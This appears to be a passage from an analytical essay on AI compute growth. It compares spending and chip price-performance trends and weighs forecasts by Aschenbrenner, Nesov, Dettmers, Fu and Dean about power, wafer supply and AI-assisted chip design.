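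The 63 per cent is the growth in spending in 2025, the latest full year measured. Epoch AI's quarterly figures add up to chip purchases of $39 billion in 2023, $120 billion in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025, in constant dollars. In 2024 spending tripled while price-performance rose only 23 per cent. In 2025 spending rose 63 per cent and price-performance 91 per cent, so better chips contributed more than extra money did. But buyers switched to Blackwell that year, and a switch like that doesn't happen every year.

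Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026, estimates that the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The 2.5-fold rate is close to 1.63 × 1.49, or about 2.4.

All the thousandfold rises in the table are unlikely because they would cost too much. If spending doubled every year and chips improved 49 per cent a year, buyers would be spending about $16 trillion a year by the time compute had grown a thousandfold. With no chip progress, they would be spending $196 trillion a year, more than the world economy produces. Spending growth therefore has to slow long before then, and the more it slows, the more chip progress matters. If chips improve 16 per cent a year instead of 49, the thousandfold rise takes only two years longer when spending doubles every year, but 29 years longer when spending is flat.

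### Purchases, stock and training runs

Growth in the total compute in use lags behind changes in purchases. Suppose the amount of compute bought each year has tripled annually for a long time, so that two-thirds of the world's compute is less than a year old. If yearly purchases then stopped growing, the total would still grow by 67 per cent in the first year, 40 per cent in the second and 29 per cent in the third, ignoring retired chips. A slowdown in chip progress would be similarly hard to see in the total at first.

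Growth in total AI computing capacity has already slowed a little. Epoch AI estimates that capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, but it grew 2.6-fold in the year to November 2026.

Compute for the largest training runs has grown faster than either, about fivefold a year since 2020. Their cost has risen 3.5-fold a year, so better price-performance accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.4. On a logarithmic scale, chips contributed less than a quarter of the growth.

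Part of the rest came from a few developers taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, and expects the leading labs' capacity to have grown about fourfold over the year. Taking a larger share can't sustain growth for long, because a company with 20 per cent of the world's compute would own all of it in four years if its share rose by half every year.

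### Gains that come only once

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that most of the current growth comes from one-time gains. In an addendum to *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, part of his essay series Situational Awareness, he expected clusters to cost $100 billion or even $1 trillion by the end of the decade, after which spending could grow only about as fast as the economy, at 2 per cent a year.

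He makes the same argument about hardware. AI chips improved faster than Moore's law because developers moved from CPUs to GPUs, manufacturers adapted the GPUs to transformers, and number formats shrank from 64 or 32 bits to 8. He expects chips to be fully specialised by about 2030, with little left to gain beyond Moore's law, and calls the period after that a "slow slog".

By his numbers, growth in training compute would slow sharply. He puts recent growth at about 3.2-fold a year and Moore's law in its best years at 10- to 30-fold per decade, or 26 to 41 per cent a year. With spending growth of 2 per cent a year added, compute would grow 28 to 44 per cent a year, and a thousandfold rise would take 19 to 28 years instead of six.

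The claim about number formats has held up well. Since he wrote, formats have shrunk from 8 bits to 4, and using smaller numbers and skipping zeros will together probably provide about another factor of two. But his fallback rate looks too high, since new nodes now bring smaller gains than that and transistors have roughly stopped getting cheaper. If the gains from specialisation run out, progress would be slower than the Moore's law he remembers, unless cheaper memory and packaging or lower profit margins made up the difference.

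### When the money stops growing

Nesov (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Slowdown After 2028* by following the largest training systems. Their costs include the buildings, power and network as well as the chips.

| Year | System | 16-bit operations per second | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 A100s | 7.2 × 10¹⁸ | |
| 2024 | 100,000 H100s | 1 × 10²⁰ | $4–5 billion |
| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwells | 1.1 × 10²¹ | $22–28 billion |
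| 2028 | projected | 1.5 × 10²² | $140 billion |

The speed of AI training systems grew about 3.55-fold a year. Nesov thinks a $140 billion system is just about plausible in 2028, but that the $770 billion system the trend would require in 2030 is plausible only if AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. If spending stops growing, speed would increase only as fast as price-performance, which he estimates improves 1.4-fold a year. Training systems would have become 2,000 times as fast in the six years to 2028, and the next 2,000-fold increase would take 22 years, until about 2050.

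The second 2,000-fold rise would take 19 years if chips improved by 49 per cent a year, 29 years at 30 per cent, and 51 years at 16 per cent.

One reader of Nesov's post disagreed, expecting price-performance to improve unusually fast until 2030. The reader thought that heavy spending on chip research would produce results and that Nvidia's margins would mostly disappear, which would cut the cost of a data centre full of Nvidia GPUs by 30 to 60 per cent. Nesov replied that even a 60 per cent cut would save only 2.8 of the 22 years. A 30 per cent cut would save about one. If the margins disappeared before 2029, the boom would be larger and the slowdown after it would look even sharper.

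Another reader estimated compute growth from chip production instead of spending. By this method, a developer's compute grows with the performance of each square millimetre of chip, the total chip area that factories produce, and the developer's share of that area. The reader expected production to grow 1.3-fold a year after the boom and performance 1.2-fold, or 1.56-fold together, which gives a 2,000-fold increase in 17 years. Nesov's method gives almost the same answer if spending keeps growing by 10 per cent a year, so the main disagreement is whether it is realistic to assume "no growth in funding".

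However, chip companies pay for research out of chip sales. If sales levelled off, research budgets probably would too, and price-performance might improve more slowly just when it had become the only source of growth in AI compute.

So far, the largest systems have roughly the computing power Nesov projected. The biggest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s according to Epoch AI's dashboard, compared with Nesov's projection of about 1.1 million for 2026. Growth looks slower after that. Meta's Hyperion should reach the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s in January 2028, which implies growth of about 2.2-fold a year, while Nesov's projection for 2028 is 15 million. A developer could link several sites to reach that level, but no single known project is on track to do so.

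AI progress might not slow as soon as compute growth does. One reader guessed that if compute growth dropped sharply by 2029, progress would not noticeably slow until 2031 or 2032, because developers need time to learn to use the hardware they have.

### Have GPUs already stopped improving?

Tim Dettmers, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University known for methods that store models in fewer bits, thinks chip progress has already ended. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, a blog post from December 2025, he argues that GPUs reached their best performance per cost around 2018. Since then, he says, manufacturers have added features that each give a one-time gain: 16-bit arithmetic, tensor cores, HBM, special units for moving data, then 8-bit and 4-bit numbers. He expects further changes to be trade-offs, in which a chip saves memory by computing less efficiently or the reverse. He also expects rack-level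 improvements to run out in 2026 or 2027.

He thinks steady progress in AI needs exponentially more computing. As long as GPUs improved exponentially, developers could buy that computing at roughly linear cost. Without better GPUs, the cost grows exponentially, and he expected scaling to continue for one or two more years.

Some of the evidence supports his view. Between the P100 and the GB300, memory bandwidth per dollar only doubled, and ordinary 32-bit speed per dollar rose even less. The 1,800-watt version of Rubin does about 2.2 trillion 16-bit operations per joule, which is no better than the B200.

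Nvidia puts little of its new silicon into wide number formats, so speeds in those formats are a poor guide to what an AI developer gets. Even in 16-bit arithmetic, a GB300 offers about 1.5 times as much peak speed per dollar as an H100 did at its 2025 price. Dettmers wrote that the last generation with significant gains had already appeared. That is hard to reconcile with Rubin's roughly twofold gain in work per megawatt, although much of that gain comes from 4-bit arithmetic and rack design, and he allowed for gains from the rack. His list explains well where past gains came from, but it supports a slowdown much better than a stop.

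Dan Fu, who leads work on low-level GPU software at the cloud company Together AI, replied a week later. In Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), he points out that recent training runs such as DeepSeek-V3 used only about 20 per cent of their chips' peak speed, and that inference often uses less than 10 per cent. He adds that existing models are a lagging indicator, because developers trained them on older hardware, and that 4-bit training had barely begun.

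Raising utilisation in training from 20 to 60 per cent would triple the useful work of every chip, but only once. Asterisk gave about 60 per cent as the highest anyone had observed on A100s, so this is an optimistic target for newer chips, which are harder to keep busy. At 49 per cent a year, chips improve threefold in less than three years. At 16 per cent, that takes more than seven years, so the same software gain would matter far more if Dettmers is right about the hardware.

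In inference, better software can close only part of the gap between a chip's actual speed and its peak. The B300 that served sixteen long conversations used less than 1 per cent of its peak, but memory bandwidth would have limited even perfect software to making it 1.6 times as fast. Larger gains would require changes to the model or the memory.

Fu and Dettmers can both be right, because Fu is mostly describing the chips people already own and Dettmers the chips they will be able to buy. They appeared together on the MAD Podcast episode *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026). According to the episode notes, Dettmers's case rests on memory movement and Fu's on unused capacity.

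### Forecasts against results

The most detailed public forecast of AI compute is *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), published in April 2025 with the AI Futures Project's scenario AI 2027. It assumes that chip performance per square millimetre of silicon, not per dollar, will improve 1.35-fold a year and that chip production will grow 1.65-fold a year, so the world's stock of AI compute will grow about 2.25-fold a year. Packaging and HBM limit production in the forecast. Their makers can double capacity each year but lose some of the increase to harder manufacturing.

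The table's result for purchases is Epoch AI's spending figures multiplied by its price-performance ratings, which measure performance the same way Dean does.

| | Dean's forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Compute bought in 2025, in H100-equivalents | 11 million | about 16 million |
| Growth of the stock in 2026 | 2.2× | 2.6× (year to November) |
| AI data-centre power at the end of 2025 | 15 GW | about 30 GW |
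| Rubin's 16-bit speed, trillion operations per second | 6,000 | 4,000 |
| Rubin's peak bit-operations, relative to an H100 | 6× | 9× |

Compute has grown faster than Dean expected, but better chips account for part of the difference only if 4-bit arithmetic is counted. In 16-bit arithmetic, Rubin's performance was a third below his forecast. Dean attributed a 1.7-fold gain to the move to TSMC's N3 process, which is about the increase in density for logic alone. The density of TSMC's example chip, which combines logic with other kinds of circuits, rose only 1.3-fold.

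Dean expected a shortage of wafers to slow the growth of chip production to about 1.25-fold a year after 2027. With chips improving 1.35-fold a year, compute would then grow 1.7-fold a year. If chips improved only 1.16-fold a year, compute would grow 1.45-fold.

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a 2026 scenario about Europe's place in AI, draws on newer work by the AI Futures Project and is more cautious. It puts growth at 2.2-fold a year now, down from 3.4-fold in the past, and projects a fall to 1.25-fold by 2031. The earlier forecast projected 435 gigawatts of AI compute by 2030, while the new one projects about 370 by 2031, up from 30 at the start of 2026. The main constraint is the supply of EUV machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. About 700 of them should exist by 2031. If they made only AI chips, their output from 2026 to 2031 could draw 780 to 870 gigawatts,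 but Europe 2031 assumes that AI gets less than half of that capacity.

That forecast is in gigawatts, so it doesn't include gains in chip efficiency. Power would rise twelvefold in five years. Compute would rise about 46-fold over the same period if work per watt grew 30 per cent a year, and about 24-fold if it grew 14 per cent a year.

Epoch AI says on its dashboard that the growth in training compute and costs appears set to continue through 2030, although its sales figures already show slower growth than in 2023.

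In 2023 Asterisk calculated that slow memory could keep training compute from growing more than threefold by 2030, but the largest runs, growing fivefold a year, passed that limit in about eight months. The calculation used the bandwidth of ordinary memory, which had grown only 30-fold in 20 years. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM) instead, and developers can also add bandwidth by adding chips. Forecasts based on a single bottleneck have tended to underestimate the number of ways around it, which is also a reason to be careful with the EUV limit.

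### Power, factories and old chips

If chips improve more slowly, more of the growth in AI compute has to come from other sources. The measure of chip progress that matters most depends on which resource is scarce. A buyer short of money needs more speed per dollar, a buyer short of electricity needs more speed per watt, and an industry short of wafers needs more speed per square millimetre of chip.

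If chips improved 16 per cent a year instead of 49, buyers would have to raise spending 2.6-fold every year, rather than double it, to keep compute tripling annually. After five years, they would be spending 3.5 times as much for the same compute as they would at the faster rate of improvement.

If chip efficiency improves more slowly, expanding compute will take more electricity. Suppose operators now use 30 gigawatts and want ten times as much compute in five years. They would need about 80 gigawatts if the average chip in use became 30 per cent more efficient each year, and about 155 if it became 14 per cent more efficient each year. With no improvement they would need 300 gigawatts, almost a quarter of total American generating capacity in 2025.

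Slower chip progress also means that upgrading existing sites adds less compute. An operator who replaces every chip after four years gets 2.9 times as much compute from the same power supply if energy efficiency grows 30 per cent a year, but only 1.7 times as much if it grows 14 per cent. Any further growth has to come from new sites, and Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build.

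**Factories.** AI chips used only about 12 per cent of the world's advanced logic capacity in 2025, so their makers have been able to expand by taking wafers from other products. If their wafer use doubled each year while total capacity grew by 15 per cent a year (Dean's estimate), AI would need all of it by 2029. Better chips postpone that date because each wafer carries more compute. Once AI uses all the capacity, AI chip production can grow only as fast as companies build factories.

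Using chips for longer would recover some of the compute growth lost to slower progress. If a used chip is worth what a buyer would pay for the same speed in a new one, it keeps 20 per cent of its original value after four years of progress at 49 per cent a year. It keeps 35 per cent if progress is 30 per cent a year, and 55 per cent if progress is 16 per cent. Owners could therefore spread the purchase price over more years when progress is slower. If they bought the same number of chips each year, doubling a chip's working life would eventually double the number in use, though each would still need power and some would fail before the end of that longer life.

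Shortages have a similar effect. The price of a new H100 fell only from about $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025, by Epoch AI's estimates, even though the GB300 offered more than twice as much performance per dollar by then. An operator with no spare electricity may still retire old chips early, since a newer chip would do more computation with the same power.

Aschenbrenner estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about 3.2 each year. With spending growing 63 per cent a year, total effective compute would then grow 7.7-fold a year if chips improve 49 per cent a year and 6-fold if they improve 16 per cent. On those numbers, even a severe slowdown in chip progress seems to have only a modest effect on total growth.

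The numbers aren't independent, however, because researchers need chips to run the experiments that lead them to better algorithms. The reader who expected AI progress to trail compute guessed that if companies stopped adding compute and staff, the rate of algorithmic progress would halve in two or three years.

Dettmers concludes that a company's large stock of chips could lose value even if no better chip replaces it. This could happen if software improves faster than scaling does and smaller models become good enough.

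### Can AI speed up its own hardware?

Better AI could design better chips, which would supply more compute for training better AI. If this feedback loop were strong enough, chip progress might accelerate instead of slowing down.

Dean expected AI to do little to speed up chip progress before 2028. In the scenario, AI companies automate much of the design of specialised chips during 2027, but this raises the average chip's performance per square millimetre only from 2.2 to 2.4 times that of an H100. The gain is small because each further improvement is harder to find and the companies use most of their automated researchers for other work. Dettmers argues that even a superintelligence would not speed up the development, manufacture and testing of HBM. That seems too strong, since AI could help engineers choose better experiments and find defects sooner. But even with good simulations, they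 would still have to wait weeks for each wafer to go through the factory.

The design of OpenAI's Jalapeño chip took about nine months, with help from AI, and about a year and a half will pass between the first working chips and most of the first large batch. If AI had cut the design to one month, the whole process would have taken 19 months instead of 27. A company that improves its chips 1.5-fold per generation, and finishes one generation before starting the next, would then progress by about 29 per cent a year instead of 20. Large chip companies already work on several generations at once, so shorter design times would help them less. To speed up progress much more, AI would have to make each generation better as well as quicker to design, or help companies build factories and memory faster.

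Fu says that current models, with human guidance, already write the kind of high-performance GPU programs that determine how much of a chip's peak speed a developer gets. A better program can run on millions of installed chips as soon as it works, without any new manufacturing. AI is therefore likely to get more speed out of existing chips before it improves the chips themselves, but only until programs reach the limits of the chips' arithmetic and memory.
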